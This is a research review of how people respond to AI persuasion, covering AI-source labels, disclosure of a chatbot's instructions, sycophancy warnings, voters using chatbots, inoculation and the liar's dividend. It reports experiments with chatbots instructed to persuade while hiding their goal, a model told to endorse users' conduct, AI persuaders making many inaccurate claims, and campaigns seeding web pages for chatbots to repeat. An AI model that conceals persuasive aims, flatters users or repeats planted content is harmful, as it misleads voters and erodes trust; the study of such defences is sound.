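Whether recognising that a message comes from a machine protects people depends on what they think of machines. Many assume that machines are more objective, accurate or unbiased than people, a rule of thumb that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called the machine heuristic. In his model of online credibility, as Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) explain in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, signs of who or what is speaking affect how believable a message seems before anyone weighs its content. If AI persuaders benefit from this, people who recognise the machine might become less wary instead of more.

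### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Studies of simple forecasting programs have found both distrust of machine advice and a preference for it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than ordinary people did.

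These findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of machines and lose it, perhaps too completely, when they see errors. Similarly, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbot users' trust started high and fell only after feedback.

In their fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time, but this gap may not come from the machine heuristic. The researchers called both kinds "an advisor" and told nobody which kind they had. Of the participants with an AI adviser, 94 percent identified it as an AI, but so did 53 percent of those with a human adviser. This mistake allows a rough test, because if people trusted advisers more because they were machines, those who took a human for an AI should have been easier to persuade. They followed their adviser on the last question about as often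 as the other participants with human advisers did, 51 percent compared with 47 percent.

The AI's lead therefore probably came from what it wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans'. When both defended a correct answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35 percent of chats, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. For example, one person arguing for a true claim wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

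One result suggests that people judge machines differently. An AI with a perfect record was much more persuasive than one that was right half the time, but a perfect record barely helped human advisers, who persuaded 51 percent of participants when they had one and 45 percent when their record was mixed. Participants also rated the always-right AI as more reliable than the half-right one, by 5.4 to 4.3 out of 7, but a perfect record did not significantly raise their ratings of human advisers. Participants may expect a machine to keep behaving as it has. Or the human advisers may have explained their correct answers so badly that they earned little credit for them.

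### Telling people that a message came from AI

A cleaner test keeps the message the same and changes only what people believe about its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of early work, describes several studies in which labeling a source as AI lowered people's opinion of it or its message. In one, readers found arguments less persuasive when researchers attributed them to AI. In another, people thought a source less competent once they knew it was AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

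For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in July 2024. Each message argued for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made no detectable difference to this effect, although about 95 percent of the people who saw the label believed it.

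The estimates don't rule out a small penalty for the AI label. Compared with the human label, it could have reduced the effect by up to 2.9 points or increased it by up to 0.8. Older readers reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. Calling the model an "expert" may have hidden some distrust.

Labels seem to matter more when people care who the author is. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues attributed human-written Airbnb profiles to AI. Participants trusted the hosts less, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Guests read a profile partly to find out what the host is like, and a machine's description may not reveal that. Labels also lower people's opinion of paintings and poems. Readers have less reason to care who wrote an argument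 about drug imports, because its quality doesn't depend on the author.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) repeated the test with live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among those who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. People could have learned little from the label, since 98 to 99 percent of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

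The British experiment is therefore a good test of labelling rules for chatbots, but it tells us little about the machine heuristic because no group thought they were talking to a person. The American experiment is a better test of the heuristic, and it found neither an advantage nor a large disadvantage for machines.

An average effect near zero could also hide opposite reactions. Wardle and colleagues studied transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, and found that some participants rejected its arguments because they thought it naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Another user might believe the same chatbot because it seems to have read everything. If such reactions cancel out, an AI label should make people's responses more varied without changing the average. Researchers could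 check this in existing data.

### Motives matter more than machinery

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label together with the chatbot's instructions. These revealed which side it would argue for and that it was to persuade with facts and evidence while concealing its goal. This group's opinions shifted by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and rated the chat as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier and did not leave sooner.

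The researchers had told all three groups that the chat came from "a campaign promoting this policy". The other two groups still shifted by about 13 points, even though they knew a campaign was behind it. The experiment can't show how much more they would have moved without knowing this, because everyone was told. It also can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's purpose from the effect of learning that the chatbot was hiding it.

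In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand got a similar result with a much vaguer message. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade removed a little under half of the AI's persuasive effect. Naming the side the AI would take made no further detectable difference. Trust in generative AI overall did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have led participants to think about motives without turning them against the technology.

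DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether people are harder to persuade when they suspect an AI of political bias. They had ChatGPT argue truthfully with 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version also described the possible political sympathies of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. In this group, 22 percent completely reversed their view, compared with 34 percent of those who read nothing. A milder message that didn't mention Altman reduced persuasion almost as much.

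The table compares these results as shares of the original effect. The figures in the first three rows are the differences in points divided by the average shift, so their ranges are approximate.

| What people learned beforehand | Share of the effect removed (percent) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | −1 | −20 to 18 |
| They were talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 0 | −17 to 16 |
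| The chatbot's purpose and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 54 | 35 to 73 |
| People can prompt AI to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 46 | 33 to 58 |
| ChatGPT is biased against their party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28 | 16 to 40 |

Much of a chatbot's influence seems to depend on people not thinking about its motives. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so put up less resistance to views they disagreed with.

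Chatbots may not deserve this reputation. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people to rate AI answers on controversial issues. They counted an answer as neutral if people on opposing sides approved of it highly and about equally. By this measure, the standard answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. The liberal-leaning answers were not necessarily wrong, since an accurate answer can please one side more than the other.

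Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it biased against them. Opinions may harden as politicians argue over "woke AI". Partisans would then resist chatbots more, even when the chatbot is right, as it was in this experiment.

### Flattery gets past the warning

A warning about motives works less well when the chatbot takes the user's side. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

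The banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective. But it barely changed how sure they were that they had been in the right, and it did not make them more willing to apologise or make amends. The estimates still allow for a small benefit, a reduction in self-righteousness of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment also had no chatbot that disagreed with people, so the evidence that flattery had an effect the banner could reduce comes from earlier work.

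The political warnings gave people a reason to argue with someone who was already contradicting them. People have less desire to doubt a chatbot that is praising them, which is what the banner was meant to make them do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banner did not change that feeling. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues recorded in the AI's first message, only flattery predicted success, although they did not assign it at random.

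### Voters who ask for advice

Most of these experiments paid people to talk to a persuader. In the 2026 midterms, some voters went to chatbots for advice on their own. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, telling it his principles and asking about each race. Tyler Black in Nashville used chatbots only for local candidates, whom he could find little news about.

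Around half of Americans now use chatbots, but Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that only 8 percent of 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October were using them for information about the election. The share was 11 percent among people under 50 and 4 percent among older adults. Most of these users wanted to know where candidates stood or whether something they had heard was true. Forty percent of them, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote.

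The voters who are easiest to persuade may be the least likely to ask a chatbot about the election. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 9 percent of undecided respondents said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15 percent of those backing Democrats and 17 percent of those backing Republicans. A chatbot that agrees with committed voters will mostly make them surer of their choice.

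Even so, chatbots reach a larger share of people than campaign texts, which about one recipient in 80 answered. If somebody slanted every chatbot these 8 percent consulted in the same direction, and each person moved 13 points, as people did in the laboratory, the average shift across all adults would be about 1 point, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.15 for campaign texts. Nothing suggests that any company did this in 2026, and people would probably notice a slant that strong.

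Voters also have less reason to be suspicious of a chatbot they ask for help than of an advertisement. An advertisement interrupts them, and they know that somebody paid for it. With a chatbot they choose the subject and the moment, and the answer looks like a response to their needs. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, which was reassuring and may have been true. Maynard worried about this situation because people see little in a helpful answer that they would recognise as persuasion. This may be why disclosing the chatbot's purpose had such a large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research finding that disclosure adds little when the intent to persuade is already obvious.

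People who don't control a chatbot can also exploit this trust. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that campaigns and influence operations now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat. A voter who would discount a claim in a candidate's leaflet might accept it from a chatbot. Warning voters that a chatbot may have hidden instructions would not help, because this chatbot would have none.

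### Will experience correct the trust?

Surveys suggest that many Americans are already wary of political advice from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll, found that 59 to 67 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. According to Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report on a survey by a foundation of American political consultants, only 1 percent of respondents trusted chatbots' answers to political questions, while 27 percent trusted national news organisations.

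This wariness keeps some people from asking AI for advice, but it may not protect those who do. Johnson calls ChatGPT "a people pleaser" but kept using it. Rafael Batista, who studies the influence of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that knowing chatbots are agreeable and persuasive is not enough to protect people. Ibrahim and colleagues' results support him on flattery, but the political experiments suggest he is too pessimistic about open disagreement.

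Experience should correct people's trust in a chatbot's accuracy wherever its mistakes come to light. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer will probably remember it. According to NPR, a research group tested seven chatbots in October 2026 and found that 13.9 percent of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The rate ranged from about one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. Anthropic objected that the researchers' automated access may have bypassed some of Claude's safeguards, but the group said it got comparable results through the ordinary website. Because chatbots differ this much, a rule of thumb about machines in general would be a poor guide, even if people learned it from experience.

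Slanted advice is harder to learn from, because nothing goes visibly wrong afterwards. There is a hint of this in the Verasight poll, where 48 percent of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate, compared with 22 percent of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults use chatbots more, so if using them made people more cautious, we might expect the reverse. But people who already trust chatbots may use them more, and the generations differ in many other ways.

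A failure to think about an AI adviser's motives looks easier to correct than a deep faith in machines would be, since a few sentences removed about half of the effect. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the same general warning worked against both GPT-4.1 and the newer Grok 4.5, which is what we would expect if what people learn carries over between models. But participants had read the warning minutes earlier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect of their disclosure to weaken as people get used to seeing it, and about 6 points of persuasion remained even among those who had just read the chatbot's instructions.

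## Whether resistance can spread when each person hears a different message

Most voters will never read a warning like Orchinik and Rand's just before they talk to a political chatbot, so they would have to learn to resist from someone who has already dealt with an AI persuader. This is easier when both people have heard the same claims.

### What a shared message makes possible

Suppose one listener in a hundred knows enough about hospital budgets to spot a false figure in a political broadcast. If 500 people hear the broadcast, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. That person can tell the others, and the correction helps all of them because they heard the same figure. Journalists and rival candidates can also hear it and reply.

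Now suppose a chatbot talks to the same 500 people privately and gives each a different false figure. About five will notice. But each has caught an error that nobody else heard, so telling a friend about it won't correct the false figure that friend was given. The five can help their friends only by warning them about the chatbot itself.

Real chatbots probably repeat themselves more than this, since there are only so many good arguments for a policy. The AI persuaders in the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If a model picked 37 claims at random from a stock of 200 for each conversation, two friends who both talked to it would have heard about seven of the same ones. They could find all seven by comparing saved transcripts, but if each remembered only three claims, they would have one in common less than 5 percent of the time.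 Forgetting may therefore hinder people from comparing notes as much as privacy does.

### Weakened doses

Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened or explained form of a persuasive trick so that they resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical treatment. It warns people that somebody will attack one of their beliefs, which motivates them to defend it, then presents and refutes a weak version of the attack, which gives them arguments to use. In McGuire's early experiments this worked better than giving people only arguments for what they already believed, and a recent replication with 679 people mostly reproduced that result.

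Compton and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Sander van der Linden and others tested inoculation on 2,167 Americans. They used a real online petition that claimed more than 31,000 scientists saw no evidence of human-caused global warming. On its own, the petition lowered people's estimates of how far climate scientists agree by 0.48 standard deviations. Telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, with a brief warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics, had a protective effect of 0.33. The effect was 0.75 for a longer version, which also explained that some of the signatories were fake (the names included Spice Girls and Star Wars characters) and that 31,000 people are only 0.3 percent of American science graduates.

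Knowing what is wrong with one petition does not help much against a different one. In another 2017 experiment, John Cook and colleagues explained only the trick of citing fake experts, without mentioning the petition. Without inoculation, the petition pushed strong supporters of free markets and other people further apart on global warming, but the explanation prevented this. This kind of inoculation matters more for chatbots, because nobody can know in advance which claims a chatbot will make to a particular person.

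### How quickly inoculation fades

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) reported five experiments with 11,759 participants. The first reused the climate petition. Reading it lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 84 to 80 percent among people who had not been inoculated, while the estimate rose from 85 to 92 percent among those who had just read an inoculation message. The protection was much weaker for participants who read the petition about 8 or 29 days after inoculation. The second experiment used Bad News, the online game about the tricks of misinformation.

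The table shows the effects in standard deviations. The last row comes from a study of Bad Vaxx, a similar game about vaccines. That study averaged its results over ten-day periods.

| Inoculation | Early effect | Effect after one to three weeks | Effect after three to four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 (8 days) | 0.28 (29 days) |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance (9 days) | none detected (29 days) |
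| Bad Vaxx game | 0.76 (days 0–10) | 0.28, possibly chance (days 11–20) | 0.31, possibly chance (days 21–30) |

People's memory of the inoculation was a better predictor of how long its effect lasted than their motivation to resist, which suggests that reminders could help. A second dose of the text after eight days raised the effect at 29 days to 0.48, but the gain over a single dose could have been due to chance. A second session of Bad News made no detectable difference after a month, while a second session of Bad Vaxx had a very large effect, though on a small sample. Inoculation by video could also last a month.

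The text kept 38 percent of its effect after 29 days, and AI conversations in the 2025 experiments kept 36 to 42 percent of theirs after a month. People may therefore forget a defence about as fast as they forget an argument, though the two figures measure different things and the match may be a coincidence. If Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which removed 46 percent of an AI's effect when people had just read it, faded at the same rate, it would remove about 17 percent a month later. A voter would need to hear it again several times during a campaign, and friends could easily repeat it.

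### Telling other people

Talking about a warning could help the person who talks, the person who listens, or both. In 2009 Compton and Pfau argued that inoculation should spread by word of mouth, because it makes people more involved in an issue and readier to discuss it. They called this spread "much more than a possibility; it is a likelihood".

Compton and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bobi Ivanov and others, which found that inoculated people talked more about the issue, and that those who talked more became more resistant. Talking may have helped them remember the arguments, or the people who talked more may have cared more about the issue to begin with. Later work found that inoculated people pass on material from the treatment and add arguments of their own. These findings don't show that their listeners became harder to persuade.

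Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, directly tested people who received messages from others. They recruited 8,525 Americans and kept 3,805 after exclusions. Some played Bad Vaxx, a game of about 15 minutes that teaches people to spot emotional storytelling, fake expertise, false appeals to what is natural, and conspiracy theories. Each player then wrote a message of at least 100 characters to protect somebody who had not played. Ten days later, people who had played Tetris instead each read one of these messages, chosen at random, and wrote their own for a third group.

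To measure the effect, the researchers showed each participant 12 invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. They subtracted the average manipulativeness rating of the neutral posts from that of the manipulative ones, so the score reflects how well participants told the two kinds of post apart rather than how suspicious they were in general.

In the ten days after reading a player's message, readers did 0.13 standard deviations better than the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The game itself had an effect of 0.76 in the ten days after people played it. The messages that readers then wrote had no detectable effect on the third group either.

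The messages also lost most of their content as people passed them on. Players often mentioned emotion, conspiracies and vaccines, but their readers mostly wrote that people should check their sources. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a voter recognize what a chatbot might be doing, and nobody can check every claim in a long conversation.

The comparison above used only about 365 people across four groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The true effect could plausibly have been as high as 0.39. Even an effect of 0.13, if real, would be useful, because a player who passed it on to six friends would create as much total resistance among them as the game created in the player.

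A warning may be more persuasive in real life than in the experiment, where participants read one message from a stranger. A friend's warning comes from a trusted person and often includes a story about what happened. But the researchers had asked every player to write a message, whereas most people who learn something about misinformation tell nobody. After a link to Bad News appeared on Reddit, discussion of the kind that might spread resistance increased there by only about 0.035 standard deviations.

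### Herd immunity

When enough people are immune to a disease, it stops spreading, which makes even those who are not immune safer. Compton and colleagues compare the spread of inoculation against persuasion by word of mouth to herd immunity, but passing on a lesson is more like vaccinating another person. Herd immunity would also protect people who had learned nothing. Whether resistance to persuasion can do that depends on how the persuasion spreads.

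A rumour travels from person to person. Let *R* be the number of people whom each believer would convince if nobody resisted. If a share *v* of the population resists completely, each believer convinces only *R* × (1 − *v*) others. The rumour dies out when that number is below 1, which happens when

*v* > 1 − 1/*R*

If each believer would convince three others, *R* is 3 and the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67 percent. Once more people than that resist, the rumour fades before it reaches most of the rest.

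Complete resistance is a generous assumption. If inoculation only halves the chance that a person believes the rumour and repeats it, inoculating everyone would only just stop a rumour with an *R* of 2. A rumour with an *R* of 3 would keep spreading, because each believer would still convince 1.5 others on average.

A chatbot that contacts each person directly does not need believers to pass its message on, so people who resist it protect only themselves. The table compares the rumour with a hypothetical chatbot that talks to 1,000 people and persuades 10 percent of those who do not resist.

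| Share of people who resist | People whom each believer in the rumour convinces | People whom the chatbot persuades | Chatbot's success rate with everyone else (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 100 | 10 |
| Half | 1.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Two-thirds | 1.0 | 33 | 10 |
| Nine in ten | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |

The chatbot persuades fewer people as resistance grows, but there is no threshold at which it suddenly fails. The last column never changes, so someone who has learned nothing is in as much danger in a wary population as in a naive one.

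Most cases will fall between the two, because people repeat what a chatbot has told them. Suppose that every two people persuaded, whether by the chatbot or by a friend, convince one more on average. With no resistance, the chatbot's 100 converts become about 200. If half the population resists both the chatbot and their friends, the chatbot persuades 50 people directly, and every four people persuaded convince one more, for a total of about 67. The risk to an unprotected person falls from 20 percent to about 13. It can't fall below 10 percent, because the chatbot persuades that share of unprotected people directly.

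Learned resistance therefore protects other people most when an AI starts a story and humans spread it, and least when people talk to the persuader alone and keep its arguments to themselves.

### Does tailoring make a message stronger?

People who worry about personalised persuasion often combine two claims that could each be true without the other. One is that an argument written for a particular person persuades that person better. The other is that people who hear different arguments in private can't help each other.

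The evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Tailoring added less than one point in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, and The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that this held for all three tailoring methods they tried.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write messages in the language of Republicans or Democrats and showed them to 4,955 Americans. Messages that matched the reader's party were more persuasive than mismatched ones by 1.7 points when they argued for a position and 0.6 points when they argued against it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

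Matching did help on some issues. It added 4.3 points to messages claiming that American elections are rigged, and 3.7 points to messages against vaccine mandates. Readers correctly guessed which party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 percent of the time, so a newer model that imitates the parties better might gain more from matching.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported a larger advantage in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people hold short online debates with a person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81 percent higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant closer to its side, with a plausible range of 26 to 161 percent. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not clearly beat people.

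The headline figure compares a personalised AI with humans, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with personal facts and GPT-4 without them, and that difference is smaller and less certain. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues were about 85 times as large, so they should carry more weight in estimating how much tailoring helps.

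The gains may be small partly because a chatbot adapts to what a person says even when it starts out knowing nothing about them. If a participant objects that a policy would hurt farmers, the chatbot replies about farmers, and a file with the participant's age and party may add little to that. None of these experiments gave a persuader months of private conversations to work from, as a companion chatbot would have, so the small effects may not hold for companions.

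### Does privacy stop people comparing notes?

Even if tailoring didn't make messages more persuasive, two voters could come away from the same chatbot with different arguments because they asked different questions. Experiments on tailoring can't show how much this matters, because each participant meets the persuader and answers the survey alone, with no chance to consult a friend in either condition.

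An experiment with pairs of friends could test whether resistance spreads when people hear different messages. A chatbot would give both members of some pairs the same claims, a few of them false, and give the members of other pairs different claims. Half of the pairs would then discuss what they had heard before answering a survey about their beliefs. If shared exposure protects people, discussion should reduce the chatbot's effect more among pairs who heard the same claims. If discussion helped both kinds of pair equally, people would be learning something from each other that does not depend on hearing the same claims.

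### Warnings about the tactic

The best argument that resistance can spread is that persuaders may use the same tactics even when their words differ. The tactic that worked best in the 2025 experiments, supplying as many facts as possible, suits any topic. In the most persuasive setup, The Decoder reports, the AI made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and almost 30 percent of them were inaccurate. Someone misled this way in a conversation about hospitals could warn a friend who was about to discuss schools with an AI.

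Older research on inoculation partly supports this. Compton and colleagues describe an experiment on the vaccine against human papillomavirus. A week after the messages, a general one about attacks on vaccines had protected young women's attitudes as well as one about that specific vaccine. Parker, Ivanov and Compton tested whether protection could cross from one subject to another in 120 participants, using unprotected sex and binge drinking as the topics. They concluded that it can. However, these are closely related temptations, and hospitals and schools may be further apart.

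The game results are a reason for caution, because the effect of Bad News, which teaches general techniques, faded faster than that of the text, which dealt with a single petition. The formats also differed, so the generality of the lesson may not be the cause. The effects of the videos, each of which taught one technique, lasted longer than the game's. It's also unclear how often such games improve people's judgement instead of only making them more suspicious. However, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 33 experiments and found that games and videos consistently helped people tell manipulative content from credible content.

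A lesson about the AI itself can be even more general. *Train Yourself as an LLM* tests a tutorial of about 15 minutes, called LLMimic, in which participants play the role of a language model. They predict the next word of a text, learn to copy example answers, and then choose whichever of two acceptable answers a reward system prefers. Along the way, they write a persuasive message about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

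Each of the 274 participants then talked with a persuasive agent based on GPT-4o. It asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a cause, or steered them towards certain hotels in New York. The agent adjusted its replies to each person's age and other characteristics, so the study tested resistance to messages that differed from person to person.

The tutorial cut persuasion success, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (*p* = .045). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups and is easy to misread as a difference in percentages. Among people who had watched the video, 32.4 percent agreed to pay the agent with no cause, so their odds of paying were 0.324 ÷ 0.676, or 0.48. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of 0.28, or a probability of about 22 percent. If the overall ratio holds in this scenario, the tutorial would have prevented about a third of the payments.

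The 95 percent range for the ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing. Participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts. Among those who agreed to give, the tutorial group promised more to the charity on average than the other group did ($72 against $63) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 against $61). But the people who agreed to give may differ between the two groups, so these averages are at most weak evidence that the tutorial taught people to tell the requests apart.

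*Train Yourself as an LLM* did not retest participants later, and the Bad News results suggest that the effect of a single game-like session may fade within days or weeks. It also did not have participants explain the lesson to anyone else. If they are like Bad Vaxx players, they would pass on a much simpler version.

A simpler lesson, such as Orchinik and Rand's warning, might lose less when people retell it. Researchers could ask people who have read the warning to explain it to friends in their own words, then measure how much an AI changes the views of friends who heard only that version. If each friend got even a third of the protection, a warned person who told three friends would double the total protection.

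## When people respond by distrusting everything

Warnings lose detail as people pass them on, and the easiest version to remember is "believe nothing." Someone who can't tell a chatbot's good claims from its bad ones can still follow this advice, and will fall for fewer false claims. It takes no practice or feedback, and it would work just as well against the next model because it doesn't depend on the habits of any one. In the race model, people who distrusted everything would have a short lag and nearly complete carry-over, but they would also stop believing people who tell them the truth.

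### What it costs to believe less

Suppose 5 percent of the messages a person receives are deceptive, and the person rejects 60 percent of the deceptive ones and 40 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 are deceptive and 950 are honest, so the person rejects 30 deceptive messages and 380 honest ones. The person rejects about 13 honest messages for every deceptive one, despite being better than chance at telling them apart.

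The table adds two people with the same discernment (a *d′* of about 0.5) but a different response bias.

| Person | Deceptive messages believed (of 50) | Honest messages believed (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 40 | 866 |
| Wary (the example above) | 20 | 570 |
| Very suspicious | 10 | 350 |

A trusting person who became wary would believe 20 fewer deceptive messages and 296 fewer honest ones. The change is worthwhile only if believing a deceptive message does at least 15 times as much harm as believing an honest one does good. That is probably true for phone calls that ask for money, because one fraudulent call can cost thousands of pounds and a genuine caller can write instead. The case is harder to make for news, or for advice about where to vote.

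Distrust makes more sense where deception is common. In the most persuasive setup of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, almost 30 percent of the AI's claims were inaccurate. If the wary person doubted only claims from a source like that, they would reject 180 inaccurate and 280 accurate claims out of 1,000, or fewer than two accurate claims for each inaccurate one. That ratio would be much higher if they doubted everybody.

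Honest speakers suffer most of the harm. In the example, they lose two-fifths of their audience. They also have less reason to spend time and money on getting things right if people will doubt them anyway.

### The liar's dividend

Dishonest speakers can gain from the same distrust. When people know that fakes exist, a liar can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend." In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they warned that convincing fakes would make it easier for liars to avoid accountability for things they had done. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* adds that teaching the public about deepfakes could make false denials more believable.

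Suppose a viewer expects everyone in a fake video to call it fake, and half of the people in genuine videos to do the same. If the viewer thinks 1 percent of such videos are fake, a denial raises the probability that this one is fake to about 2 percent. If the viewer thinks 20 percent are fake, the same denial raises it to about 33 percent.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested the idea on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a reply, invented by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

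After written stories, the reply about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with no reply, and the reply that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even participants from the other party became more favourable.

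Videos were harder to explain away. Calling a video a deepfake made no detectable difference in three of four comparisons. The exception was the reply that blamed opponents, when it was tested in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. By then only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in February 2021. The dividend may therefore grow with awareness, as Chesney and Citron feared. But the two samples came from different platforms, and the reply about uncertainty, which should benefit most from doubt about what is real, still had no detectable effect.

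It is also unclear how much of the dividend is new, since politicians denied scandals long before anyone could fake a video. Schiff and colleagues found that the reply about uncertainty did better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations. It also did better than a plain denial by 0.06, but that difference could have been due to chance. In another experiment, a fact-check removed the politician's gain, which had been only 0.08.

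*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a larger dividend for video. In early 2024, 182 German participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and imagined that a social media post had accused the politician of being drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology.

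This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing. An apology admits the offence, and doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings, so much of the rest may have come from the admission. The German participants also knew nothing about the politicians, while some of the Americans had seen the videos before. A denial may work best on people who have no other information.

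### Warnings that spill over onto true news

Warnings and media-literacy lessons can make people doubt true news as well as false. In autumn 2022, researchers tested six such messages on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook, and a control group saw none of the messages. Everyone then rated the accuracy of true and false claims on a four-point scale. The table shows the changes in the United States, in points on that scale.

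| What people saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stressed who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stressed the evidence | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting false news | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | no clear change | −0.10 |
| News report about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same kind of report, noting that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

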